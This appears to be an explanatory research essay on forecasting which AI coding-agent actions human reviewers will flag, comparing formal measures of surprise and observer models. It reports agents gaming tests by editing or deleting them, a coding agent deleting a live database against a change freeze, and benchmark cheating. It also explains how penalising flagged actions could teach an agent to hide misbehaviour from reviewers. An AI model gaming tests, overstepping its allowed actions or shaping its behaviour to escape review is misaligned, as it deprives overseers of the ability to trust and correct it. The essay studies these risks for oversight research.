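# Using models of human surprise to forecast which agent actions overseers will flag

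## What would be forecast, and what would the forecast be for?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites, to complete a task. Its supervisors may watch it work, approve individual actions or read the record afterwards. Many of their objections seem to start from surprise at something the agent did. Psychologists, roboticists and traffic researchers have built mathematical models of what people expect and how far an event departs from it. These models might forecast which of an agent's actions a supervisor will object to. A developer could use the forecast to direct the supervisor's attention, or to train the agent to avoid actions that are forecast to draw objections, and these two uses have very different consequences.

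In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes that case among 695 documented incidents with deployed agents. In some of the others, supervision had lapsed while the system still seemed to be working well.

### A failing test and four ways to deal with it

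Suppose an online shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more. An automated test checks that an order of exactly 100 euros gets the discount. The test fails because a programmer wrote "more than 100" in the code instead of "100 or more". A developer asks a coding agent to fix the failing test.

The agent might correct the comparison in the source code, which is what the developer wants. It might also edit the test to accept the full price, rerun the tests to check the current results, or delete the test. Every action except the rerun would leave no failing tests, but only the first would fix the shop's code.

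*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model, which reads and produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to a running history and sends the whole history back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting anything. The recorded sequence of actions and observations is the agent's trajectory.

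A harness can also pause for a person's decision before it carries out an action outside some permitted scope. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which the system pauses the action, shows the person the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. That person is a reviewer, and so is anyone who watches the agent live or inspects the trajectory later. A reviewer flags an action by blocking it, interrupting it or reporting it as needing attention.

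An agent may delete a test partly because of its training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it produces some behaviour more often. In reinforcement learning, a numerical score called the reward determines which behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of coding agents commonly base the reward on whether tests pass, because a computer can check that without a human judge. But passing tests only approximates what people want. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, and Gui lists editing and deleting tests among the known ways to earn it without doing the work. Earning reward this way is usually called reward hacking.

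Agents tamper with tests outside training too. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". They also built coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so any agent that passes must have cheated. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, found that four newer models cheated on 78 to 100% of these tasks. Because the tasks can't be passed honestly, that figure gives little idea of how often an agent would tamper with a test when the bug is as easy to fix as the shop's.

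### Surprising, flagged and harmful

An action can surprise the reviewer, lead the reviewer to flag it, or do damage. Deleting the test may well do all three, but each of these effects also occurs without the other two.

An action can be surprising and nothing more. For example, before changing any code, the agent reads three years of the project's history to find out who chose the 100-euro threshold. The developer did not expect this but is unconcerned and lets it continue, and no harm results.

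A developer can flag an action that didn't surprise them. Suppose the agent corrects the comparison exactly as the developer expected, but the developer stops it because the team wants a person to sign off every change to pricing code. Flags of this sort are probably common. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people who shared web tasks with an agent. The participants stepped in to correct mistakes, but also because they had a preference they had never stated (such as a brand of toothpaste) or wanted to take over a fiddly page themselves.

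The worrying case is an action that is harmful but not surprising. The agent edits the test so that it accepts the full price, the tests pass, the reviewer approves, and customers with 100-euro orders pay too much. None of this need look odd. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that 37% of 1,259 performance fixes by coding agents changed at least one test file. Among the 472 fixes that touched tests, 25% modified existing test cases, another 19% both added and modified cases, and three removed tests. These fixes were meant to improve speed rather than repair bugs, and most of the test edits were presumably legitimate. Still, a reviewer used to such work would find an edited test ordinary and a deleted one startling, although in the shop's case both leave the same bug in place. Passing tests also make reviewers less careful. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar,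 Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they rarely watched agents live, skimmed much of the output and often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

Harm therefore needs to be measured separately from approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this for its coding agent. A model graded past sessions on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions in which a person had approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The sample consisted of sessions that a safety system had already picked out as suspicious, so the figure doesn't estimate how common such harm is in ordinary use, but it does show that harm can occur even when a person approves each action.

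Surprise and flags also depend on the observer. The same event can surprise one observer and not another, or surprise the same observer at one time and not another, a point that *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a work on road traffic, takes from earlier cognitive science. Modgil (2026) ran a small test with flags in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*. Three annotators with the same written instructions read the same 56-action trajectory of a bug-fixing agent and marked where someone should intervene. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test covered only one trajectory, but it suggests that forecasters may have to specify which reviewer's flags they are predicting.

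### From an action to a probability

The forecast starts with the context (the task and the trajectory so far) and the action the agent proposes to take next. An observer model then estimates what the reviewer expects, usually as a probability for each possible action. For the shop's failing test, it might give 70% to editing the source, 24% to rerunning the tests, 5% to editing the test and 1% to deleting it. These numbers are invented, and getting real ones is a large part of the difficulty.

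The next step is to compute a surprise score. According to *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), a study of how programs can model other minds, the simplest score is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave the action. With natural logarithms, editing the source scores about 0.4, rerunning the tests 1.4, editing the test 3.0 and deleting it 4.6.

The last step is the flag predictor, a model that turns the score into a probability that the reviewer will flag the action. Its builders would fit it to past cases where they know the score and whether the reviewer flagged the action. They might find, for example, that the reviewer flags 60% of actions that score 4.6. If they find instead that the flag rate hardly changes with the score, surprise is no use for forecasting flags, however well the earlier steps work.

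According to *Surprise* (2013), surprise directs people's attention to explaining why an event happened, which is a reason to expect some connection between surprise and flagging. But an overseer who notices a strange action may still not flag it, for reasons unrelated to what they expected. The conditions for intervening in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) include having the authority, skill and willingness to act, and understanding the situation correctly. For example, a junior developer may find a deleted test very strange but assume that the agent knows better.

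One can also skip the middle of the chain. Guo and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance of an intervention directly:

P(intervention | trajectory so far, current observation, proposed action)

It uses no surprise score. The case for the longer route is partly that interventions are scarce. People intervened at about one step in eight in their dataset, so the 1,247 training steps contain only about 150 interventions to learn from. An observer model can also learn from uneventful steps, since these are evidence of what normally happens. But each extra step in the forecast adds errors, and only experiments can settle whether the advantage outweighs them. Part of the longer route has a precedent in robotics. *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators*, by Reitter, Xu and colleagues, treated a robot's departure from the path its operator would have planned as a sign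 that the operator would be surprised.

A flag predictor forecasts a person's reaction to an agent's behaviour, while a monitor is an automated system that scores the behaviour itself for signs of misconduct. Anthropic's coding agent has a monitor, a classifier that blocks actions it rates as destructive or irreversible. In Anthropic's test of 1,053 paid testers, only 143 stopped a planted dangerous command, so a very accurate flag predictor would have forecast approval for most of the rest.

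### Three uses, one of which changes the agent

The most obvious use is to choose which actions a person reviews, since agents now take too many steps for people to approve each one, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states. Designers already use informal versions of surprise to make this choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists novelty among the reasons to send an action to a person, along with irreversibility, scope, cost and the agent's own lack of confidence, and *Agent-Native Applications* lists unusual behaviour as a trigger for manual review. A flag predictor would replace these informal versions with an estimate of what the reviewer would object to if they saw the action. It would also miss whatever the reviewer tends to miss, which is a reason to keep criteria such as irreversibility alongside it.

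The forecast could also tell the agent when to explain itself or ask. If the shop's threshold really had changed and the test was out of date, editing the test would be right, and saying so beforehand would save the developer from interrupting to ask why. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, proposed giving such explanations before the surprise rather than waiting for a question. Guo and colleagues built a web agent that asks for input only when the model predicts that the user would probably step in. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and hand an impossible task to a person, the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% on one set of tasks, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. They used no forecast, so the result supports asking in general but doesn't show whether predicted surprise is a good way to time it.

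The remaining use is to include the forecast in the reward. During training, the agent would still earn reward for passing tests, but would lose some of it whenever the predictor gave one of its actions a high probability of being flagged.

Using the forecast as a training penalty differs in kind from the other two uses because it changes the agent. A forecast that sorts a reviewer's queue or times a message leaves the agent's inclinations as they were, and its errors result in missed reviews or needless interruptions. A penalty pushes the agent towards whatever earns a low forecast and is easiest to learn. When deleting the test is penalised, the agent may learn to correct the comparison instead. It may also learn to edit the test, which the invented observer model above rates as five times likelier than deletion, and which leaves customers paying too much. In that case the penalty has taught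 concealment, since the chance of a flag goes down while the unwanted behaviour continues. The forecast may also stop being accurate, because its builders fitted it to the trajectories of an agent that had never faced the penalty, and the trained agent will behave differently.

The first question is whether a model can estimate a given reviewer's chance of flagging a given action better than simpler methods can. The second is whether optimising against the forecast teaches an agent to behave better or to misbehave in ways that reviewers find unremarkable. Even an accurate forecast could teach the agent to misbehave, because a perfect forecast of what reviewers flag also reveals what they miss.

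Little research directly addresses either question. Guo and colleagues come closest on the first, but their study used 20 people and everyday web tasks in which the agent had nothing to hide. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe empirical work on how people oversee agents as scarce, and 12 of the 17 developers in their own study worked at one company. Most of the remaining evidence comes from psychology, robotics, driving research and language modelling, where the observers were doing something other than overseeing agents. A reviewer scrolling through an agent's commands usually has far less practice than a driver, who has watched cars for years, but more time than the second or so a driver has to react when a car swerves.

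## How is surprise turned into a number?

A flag predictor based on surprise needs a score for each action, and researchers don't agree on how to calculate one. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares ten measures from neuroscience and related fields. Most have two versions, usually depending on whether the observer allows for a sudden change in the world, for a total of 18 definitions. The choice matters because the same action can count as surprising under one formula but not another.

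### What the formulas compare

The taxonomy opens with someone who expects a warm, sunny morning because of the forecast but finds snow in the street. One way to score the surprise is to measure how far the weather was from the prediction. If the person expected 20 degrees and the thermometer shows minus 1, the error is 21 degrees. Modirshanechi and colleagues call this measure observation mismatch. It does not account for how sure the person was.

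Probabilistic mismatch scores surprise using the probability the person gave to what happened. Snow scores higher if they gave it a 1% chance than if they gave it a 30% chance.

Belief mismatch measures how much the snow changes the person's mind, for instance about whether to trust the forecaster. It needs the most information, because the probability of snow alone doesn't determine how far the person's trust will fall.

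Prediction errors suit quantities, such as how many lines of code an AI agent changes. They add little when the agent chooses between different kinds of action, because there is no natural distance between, for example, deleting a test and rerunning it. The standard way to code such a choice is as a list of zeros with a single one. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the absolute error is then exactly twice 1 − P, where P is the probability of the chosen action, so the error adds no information beyond P.

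They also give a rule for when two formulas are interchangeable. If one score always rises when the other does, whatever the observer believes, the two carry the same information, and no experiment on people's reactions can support one over the other. This holds for 1 − P and the negative logarithm of P, so a flag predictor flexible enough to fit any curve would gain nothing by switching between them.

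### Scoring an action by its probability

In the same example of the shop's failing test, a second developer has often seen coding agents edit tests and so finds such edits less odd than the first developer did. This developer gives a probability of 0.60 to editing the source code, 0.25 to editing the test, 0.14 to rerunning the tests and 0.01 to deleting the test. These numbers are also invented.

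Researchers call the score from the earlier example surprisal, or Shannon surprise. With logarithms to base 2 instead of natural ones, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit:

surprisal(x) = −log2 P(x)

Surprisal is above zero even for the action that the observer most expected. Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso (2004), in *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents*, proposed a formula that starts at zero:

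surprise(x) = log2(1 + max P − P(x))

Here max P is the probability of the most likely action, so the score depends on how far x falls behind the favourite. It reaches its maximum of 1 only if the observer was certain that something else would happen. Residual information, from *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, uses a ratio instead of a difference:

residual information(x) = log2(max P / P(x))

This equals the surprisal of x minus the surprisal of the most likely action.

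| Action | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Macedo's measure | Residual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit the test | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.43 | 1.26 |
| Rerun the tests | 0.14 | 2.84 | 0.55 | 2.10 |
| Delete the test | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.67 | 5.91 |
| Open one of 64 equally likely files | 0.016 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |

All three formulas rank the first four actions in the same order, as they always will when the actions are alternatives at a single moment, but they space the scores differently. Macedo's measure gives the deletion and the rerun nearly the same score, and it would give an action with a one-in-a-million chance only 0.68. Residual information would give that action about 19 bits.

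The last row comes from a different moment, when the agent is about to open one of 64 files and the developer has no idea which. Whichever it opens, the surprisal is 6 bits, nearly as much as for deleting the test, while the other two scores are zero. A predictor that recommended a review for anything above 5 bits of surprisal would send the developer each of these harmless file openings.

Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, illustrate the same problem with a driver who parks next to a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate. This is very unlikely, but the driver isn't surprised because they expected no particular car. In another example, two colleagues both give the same candidate for chief executive a 25% chance. The first gives a different candidate 75%, while the second has no opinion about any of the four candidates. Faraji and colleagues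 argue that the first should be more surprised if the 25% candidate wins. Surprisal is 2 bits for both colleagues, but residual information is about 1.6 bits for the first and zero for the second.

Residual information has another advantage for continuous outcomes, such as a car's position. Calculating surprisal requires dividing the road into small intervals, and the score grows without limit as the intervals shrink. Macedo's measure falls towards zero, while residual information approaches a fixed value because the interval size cancels out of the ratio.

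That cancellation depends on equal intervals, and an agent's possible commands don't divide into equal units. There may be 60 slightly different ways to write the correct fix. If a program treats them as separate actions with a probability of 0.01 each, editing the test becomes the most likely single action, at 0.25. Residual information is then zero for editing the test and 4.64 bits for every version of the correct fix, the same as for deleting the test. So before applying the formula, a builder has to decide which commands count as the same action, and a poor decision can reverse the result.

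Actions can also have several parts, each more or less surprising. *Artificial Surprise* (2009), a review chapter by Macedo, Cardoso and others, describes a model that adds up the scores of the parts. If an observer is certain that a building is a hotel with a steep roof but finds a home with a flat roof, each error scores 1, for a total of 2. The chapter also gives the objection that someone who knows flat roofs usually belong to homes would stop being surprised by the home after seeing the roof. Surprisal avoids this double counting if it uses the probability of each part given the parts before it. Suppose the agent deletes the test (6.64 bits) and then removes the test's name from a settings file. If the developer would expect that second step after half of all deletions, it adds only 1 bit.

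### Do people's ratings follow the formulas?

Macedo and colleagues tested their formula on ten people, who read 20 short descriptions of elections and sports contests with two to four candidates or teams. In one, the forecast gave candidates A and B a 45% chance each and C 10%. The participants stated their own probability for each result and rated their surprise at the actual one, sometimes giving the rating first. The researchers then put each person's probabilities into the competing formulas and compared the results with that person's ratings.

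Participants felt no surprise when the most likely candidate won, even if that candidate had only a 40% chance and an equally strong rival. The formula with the logarithm fitted best; its average correlation with the ratings was 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). The plain difference, max P − P(x), was almost as good at 0.97. The score 1 − P reached only 0.81, mainly because it gives a positive score even to the most likely candidate.

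This is weaker support for the formula than a correlation of 0.98 suggests. The researchers added the logarithm after seeing these same ratings, which partly explains the good fit. They left surprisal out of the comparison because its range differs from that of the ratings, which makes some of their measures of fit meaningless. They could still have calculated its correlation with the ratings, so we can't tell from the experiment how much worse surprisal would have done. Residual information wasn't compared because it didn't exist yet. The finding that favourites cause no surprise supports its zero point, but not its much steeper rise for rare events.

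Later experiments by members of the same group tested surprise at quiz answers and at wins and losses in lotteries. In the preliminary results (Macedo, Cardoso and Reisenzein, 2006), the probability of the alternatives again affected people's surprise, but the effect was fairly weak and seemed to occur only in particular situations. Macedo's measure and residual information both depend on the most likely alternative, so it isn't safe to assume that either will beat surprisal for reviewers of AI agents.

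The formulas in the 2004 experiment also used each participant's own probabilities. Anyone forecasting a reviewer's flags will usually have to estimate these, which may make the scores much less accurate. For *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018), Chhibber, Goh and colleagues asked 106 people online which of a set of facts they found surprising. One of their programs scored each fact by how little a Wikipedia article resembled the others in its category. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with people's average judgements. Participants were also far less likely to call a fact surprising if they already knew it, and the program had no information about what each person knew. The missing probabilities probably explain part of the drop from 0.98 to 0.27, but not all of it, because trivia differ from elections in many ways.

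### Scoring a change of mind

Bayesian surprise measures how much an action changes the observer's beliefs about something they can't see directly. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 99% chance that the agent is doing the task and a 1% chance that it is taking a shortcut. The developer also thinks that an agent doing the task would have a 0.5% chance of deleting the test, and an agent taking a shortcut would have a 50% chance.

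The overall probability of a deletion is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.01, as in the table. Almost exactly half of that comes from the shortcut. So by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the deletion raises the developer's belief in a shortcut from 0.01 to about 0.50. The usual way to turn this shift into a number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following term for each hypothesis h:

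new belief(h) × log2(new belief(h) / old belief(h))

Here that gives 0.5025 × log2(0.5025 / 0.01) + 0.4975 × log2(0.4975 / 0.99), or about 2.35 bits.

The divergence isn't symmetric, and Chhibber and colleagues note that researchers use both directions. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* weights the logarithms by the new beliefs, as above. Modirshanechi and colleagues weight them by the old beliefs, which would give 0.93 bits for the same deletion. A threshold from one paper may therefore be meaningless in another.

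Bayesian surprise doesn't count actions that are unusual but uninformative. If agents of both kinds rerun the tests with probability 0.14, a rerun has a surprisal of 2.84 bits but a Bayesian surprise of zero. There is some physiological evidence that people respond to belief change. In *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"*, the size of the belief change correlated with how children's pupils reacted to surprising events.

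But an action can also be uninformative because the observer is used to it. Suppose the developer thinks that an agent doing the task edits the test with probability 0.25, and one taking a shortcut does so with probability 0.30. Seeing the edit then raises the developer's belief in a shortcut from 1% to only 1.2%, so the Bayesian surprise is less than a thousandth of a bit. In the shop's case, the edit leaves the same bug in place as the deletion does.

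Repetition lowers the score too. If the agent deletes a second test and then a third, the Bayesian surprise is 0.91 bits for the second and 0.01 for the third, because by the third deletion the developer is already almost certain that the agent is taking a shortcut. Surprisal also falls, to about 2 bits and then 1. But the developer would probably be no less inclined to stop the third deletion than the first, so an action with low surprise can still have a high chance of being flagged.

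Bayes factor surprise applies to observers whose beliefs have become settled. It divides the probability a new observer would give an action by the probability the current observer gives it. If a developer gave deletions a 5% chance when the agent was new, and 1% after months of good behaviour, a deletion scores 5. Modirshanechi and colleagues classify this as a measure of whether the world has changed, which could be useful when a company replaces the model inside an agent without telling its users.

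Confidence-corrected surprise, which Faraji and colleagues introduced, compares the observer's old beliefs with those that a person with no prior opinion would form from the action alone. In the example, such a person would start at 50:50 and be 99% sure of a shortcut after seeing one deletion. The developer's old belief put the chance of a shortcut at 1%, which gives a score of 6.5 bits.

### From formulas to traffic

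*Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, from the driverless-car company Waymo, applies four of these scores to real traffic. The probabilities come from a model trained on recorded driving to predict where road users will go. The model takes in the lanes, the traffic lights and each vehicle's recent movements, and produces a set of possible paths, with a probability for each path and a spread of likely positions at each moment along it.

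To calculate surprisal or residual information, the researchers compared a car's position with what the model had predicted a second earlier. For Bayesian surprise, they compared two predictions about the same future moment, one made two seconds before the other. Comparing predictions can give an earlier signal because hard braking changes a car's predicted position before it has much effect on its actual position.

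The researchers found Bayesian surprise too sensitive. For example, when a car on a motorway has its indicator on, the driver behind can't tell whether it is about to change lanes or the indicator has been left on by mistake. Either answer changes the prediction a good deal, but neither would surprise anyone. The researchers therefore designed a measure called Antithesis, which uses the same formula but counts only outcomes that have become more likely and had a low probability before, meaning that their surprisal was above the average for the old prediction.

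In the shop example, suppose the developer thinks the agent will end up fixing the source (0.50), editing the test (0.48) or deleting it (0.02). The agent then opens the test file, and the probabilities move to 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02. Bayesian surprise is 0.54 bits, but Antithesis is zero because editing the test was already an expected outcome and deleting it has become no more likely. If the probabilities had moved to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 instead, Antithesis would be about 4.3 bits. Ignoring shifts towards expected outcomes is an advantage for a driver, but for the developer it means that Antithesis does not register the edit, which may be the most likely way for the agent to do harm.

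The Waymo paper illustrates its scores with two events. In one, a car suddenly cuts in front of its neighbour, and in the other a car brakes sharply while turning right. The researchers expected peaks at about 5 and 5.5 seconds into the recordings. Residual information gave a cleaner signal than surprisal, which stayed above zero during ordinary driving, and Antithesis was at zero more often than Bayesian surprise. But the researchers chose both events because they looked surprising, and nobody rated how surprising they were from moment to moment. The examples show that one can calculate the scores in a complicated setting, and leave open how well they match what drivers feel. (Whether such scores predict when drivers react is a separate matter, which later work has tested.)

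The paper also doesn't settle how to tell which surprising events matter to the observer. A pedestrian suddenly crossing a path in a nearby park may be very surprising, but a driver on the motorway has no reason to care. The same is true of a car that stops without warning on a parallel road, or one that changes lanes to move further away. Waymo's researchers suggest counting only behaviour that could affect what the observer is doing, but they don't test any particular rule.

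A driver can judge whether another car's surprising move matters by whether the car might get in the way. A reviewer has no such test for an agent's actions. If the agent unexpectedly reads three years of project history, the reviewer can ignore it, but an equally unexpected look at a file of customer passwords would matter a great deal. None of the formulas above can distinguish the two actions if the reviewer thought them equally unlikely, so a flag predictor will also need information about what the reviewer cares about.

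### Rarity, learning and slow drift

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, argue that scores for single events measure rarity rather than learning. Their example is a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely. Each throw lands somewhere improbable, so its surprisal is high, yet nobody is surprised or learns anything. Maguire, Moser and colleagues, in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, similarly hold that an observation surprises people when it undermines their current explanation and points to a different cause.

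Residual information is zero for every spot on the dartboard, but Wang and colleagues object that only an all-knowing observer can find the most likely outcome. The objection seems too strong for forecasting flags, because the relevant action is the one the reviewer thinks most likely, whether or not the reviewer is right. With four possible actions, a program can look up which one that is. The objection has more force when the agent can write any command, since no program can check the probability of every possible command.

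They have a different complaint about Bayesian surprise, which is that observers with a lot of past evidence become stubborn. Suppose the developer now trusts the agent enough to put the chance of a shortcut at one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred. The same deletion then raises that estimate to only 1%, and the Bayesian surprise drops from 2.35 bits to 0.05. Surprisal rises from 6.65 to 7.63 bits, and confidence-corrected surprise rises slightly. The formulas therefore give opposite predictions about whether a trusting reviewer is more likely to object to a deleted test, which an experiment with real reviewers could settle.

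The point about single events matters most when an agent misbehaves gradually. Suppose an agent takes ten small steps, each twice as likely if it is taking a shortcut as if it is doing the task. Together, the steps raise the developer's belief in a shortcut from 1% to 91%. No single step has a Bayesian surprise above 0.09 bits, so a predictor that scores steps one at a time would not select any of them for review. Comparing the developer's beliefs at the start and the end gives 5.6 bits, more than twice the score for the deletion.

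Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to track mutual information as observations build up. Mutual information is how much knowing a system's input reduces uncertainty about its output. They tested the remedy with machine learners in simulations, including one of pollution mapping. The results support looking at more than one event, but they don't show that people become surprised in this way.

Waymo's method already offers a simpler option, which is to choose how old the earlier prediction should be. In both driving events, a longer gap between the two predictions produced higher and earlier peaks in Antithesis. A flag predictor could compare a reviewer's current beliefs with those from ten or fifty steps ago. That would work only for reviewers who remember the earlier steps and put them together, and someone skimming a long trajectory may do neither.

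## How can a program estimate what a reviewer expects?

The formulas for surprise require the reviewer's expectations as an input, and so far the examples have used made-up numbers for the shop developers' expectations. A program has to estimate a real reviewer's expectations, because nobody can stop an agent at every step to ask what the reviewer thinks it will do next. Cognitive scientists have long worked on a similar problem, predicting what people expect of someone they are watching. Language models can estimate expectations more quickly, but their probabilities differ from people's in ways that matter for predicting flags.

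### Working backwards from actions to goals

*Satisficing Mentalizing* gives the example of a colleague who walks towards the office kitchen with a mug. An onlooker infers that she wants coffee and believes there is some, even if the onlooker knows it has just run out. Inverse planning is a way to program this kind of inference. The program assumes that the person or agent it observes has a goal and pursues it without much wasted effort. It works out which goals would make the actions so far sensible, and uses the likely ones to predict the next action. An action is surprising if no likely goal explains it.

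For the shop's failing test, suppose the developer thinks the agent has one of two goals: to fix the discount, or just to get rid of the failure. For each goal, the program gives every action a value, which is what the action contributes to the goal minus what it costs. A common formula, which *Satisficing Mentalizing* also uses, turns these values into probabilities:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all actions

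β measures how reliably the observer expects the agent to pick the best action. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. The table uses a β of 1 and invented values. Its last column assumes the developer gives a 99% chance to the goal of fixing the discount and 1% to the other goal.

| Action | Value for fixing the discount | Probability | Value for removing the failure | Probability | Developer's forecast |
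|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source | 3 | 70% | 0 | 3.5% | 69% |
| Rerun the tests | 2 | 26% | −1 | 1.3% | 25% |
| Edit the test | 0 | 3.5% | 2 | 26% | 3.7% |
| Delete the test | −1 | 1.3% | 3 | 70% | 2.0% |

The program then updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' theorem. If the agent edits the test, the developer's belief that the agent only wants to remove the failure rises from 1% to 7%. If another test then fails, the developer gives the agent a 6% chance of deleting it instead of 2%, so the deletion would be less surprising than if the agent hadn't edited the first test.

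The forecast also depends on how competent the developer thinks the agent is. With a β of 2, an agent that wants to fix the discount would delete the test only 0.03% of the time, down from 1.3%. A developer who expects agents to make mistakes should find the deletion much less surprising.

Some actions serve neither goal. Renaming the shop's logo file is unlikely under either goal, so it would surprise the developer but reveal little about which goal the agent has.

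### How well inverse planning matches people's ratings

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compared an inverse-planning program with human ratings. It used 8,400 short animations of a cone, cube or sphere moving towards objects, combined into 3,360 trials. Each trial starts with videos of how the shape usually behaves. For instance, it might always go to the same one of two objects and jump over a wall to get there. A test video then shows the shape doing something expected or something surprising, such as going to the other object or jumping although the wall has gone. Other trials test whether the viewer infers a hidden obstacle from a detour, or a preference from the effort the shape is willing to make.

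The program rebuilds each scene in a physics simulator. It tries many guesses about how much the shape wants each object and how much effort each movement takes, and gives more weight to guesses that reproduce the earlier videos. Its surprise score is the average distance between the paths it predicts for the test video and the path the shape takes.

The researchers recruited 300 people online to rate 240 of the test videos from 0 to 100, with ten ratings per video. In every pair, people rated the surprising version higher on average than the expected one. Individual ratings put the two versions in the right order 91% of the time, and the program did so 96% of the time. This doesn't show that the program is a better judge than a person, because each participant saw only one version of a trial. The 91% therefore comes from comparing different people's ratings, which also differ for other reasons.

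A neural network that learned to predict the paths from examples, with no built-in planner, scored 90%. But when the researchers trained it without one type of trial and then tested it on that type, its score fell to 65% (guessing would give 50%). Inverse planning still scored 94%. The network had relied partly on shortcuts. For example, in some types of trial the shape always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle, and the network used this pattern instead of working out what the shape wanted. A flag predictor trained on one kind of coding task could fail on another kind for the same reason.

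These results leave many questions open. Ranking two videos by how surprising they are is easy if researchers designed them to differ, and the score ignores whether the program's gap in surprise is as large as people's. The program also received the exact position of every object. It measures surprise as a distance, which works for paths across a floor but not for commands. For a coding agent, the program's builders would have to use probabilities, as in the table above, and list the possible goals and costs themselves.

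### What the agent knows, and what the reviewer thinks it knows

An odd action may make sense if the agent lacks some information. For example, an agent that hasn't opened the shop's pricing rules might edit the test because it believes that "more than 100" is correct. A reviewer who keeps track of what the agent has read would be less surprised by the edit.

A program called POPKI adds this to inverse planning. *Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2024) tests it by adding barriers that block the shape's view to the AGENT animations. In some trials, the shape saw only one of two objects and went to it, then later saw both and chose the other. People found this less surprising than when the shape switched after knowing about both objects all along, since going to the only object it had seen hadn't revealed a preference.

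The researchers asked 84 people to rate how surprising 48 test videos were, then calculated the difference in ratings between the surprising and expected versions in each pair. These differences had a correlation of 0.85 with POPKI's and only 0.38 with the neural network's. The network rated the expected version as more surprising in 42% of the pairs. However, the 0.85 is based on just 24 pairs, and the researchers standardised POPKI's scores in a way that gave nearly the same difference to every trial in which the shape had known about both objects. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect that POPKI lowers its score when the shape lacks knowledge, and be weak evidence that POPKI predicts finer differences.

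A program can find out what a coding agent has seen more easily than what a person has seen, because the agent's harness records every file it opens. But to forecast a flag, the program has to estimate what the reviewer thinks the agent has seen. People often assume that others know what they know, so a developer who has known the pricing rules for years may not notice that the agent never read them.

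In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp built an observer model that starts from this self-centred assumption. They collected 687 paths that people took through small on-screen mazes. In some mazes, participants saw the whole layout and their exit. In others, they saw the whole layout but not which of four exits was theirs, or they saw their exit but only the part of the maze around them. A full model combined every goal a participant might have with every belief they might hold about the maze, but the beliefs had to be simplified because a grid of 13 by 20 squares has about 10^78 possible arrangements of walls. Pöppel and Kopp therefore allowed only two beliefs about the walls. Either the participant knew the map, or they assumed that unseen squares were free.

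The alternative, a switching model, starts by assuming that the participant knows everything the observer knows, and adds up the surprisal of each move. When the total passes a threshold, it compares three simple models on the moves so far, continues with the best one and raises the threshold by half. It predicted the paths better than the full model, with an average total surprisal of 34.2 against 43.7 (in natural-log units), and took 2.6 milliseconds per path instead of 33. Part of its advantage in prediction may come from hindsight, because its score for a path seems to apply the final model even to moves made before the switch. When participants didn't know which exit was theirs, the two approaches performed almost equally well.

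Pöppel and Kopp measured how well the models predicted people's moves, but nobody rated how surprising the moves were. The switching model could still be tested on reviewers, who may also begin with a simple picture of the agent and reconsider only after several surprises. If they do, many of their flags may be based on that simple picture. An observer model that always accounted for what the agent had and hadn't read would then forecast too few flags, because it would treat some actions as expected that a reviewer would stop before considering what the agent had read.

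### Surprise as trouble finding an explanation

Inverse planning assumes that the reviewer has expectations before the agent acts. Foster and Keane, in *Predicting Surprise Judgments from Explanation Graphs*, point out that people often have none. Someone watching television, for example, hasn't thought about whether a rock will come through the window. In their theory, surprise is a person's sense of how hard an event is to explain once it has happened. Finding your belt missing from your jeans is more surprising than finding your wallet missing from your pocket, because you quickly think of theft for the wallet but hardly any explanation comes to mind for the belt.

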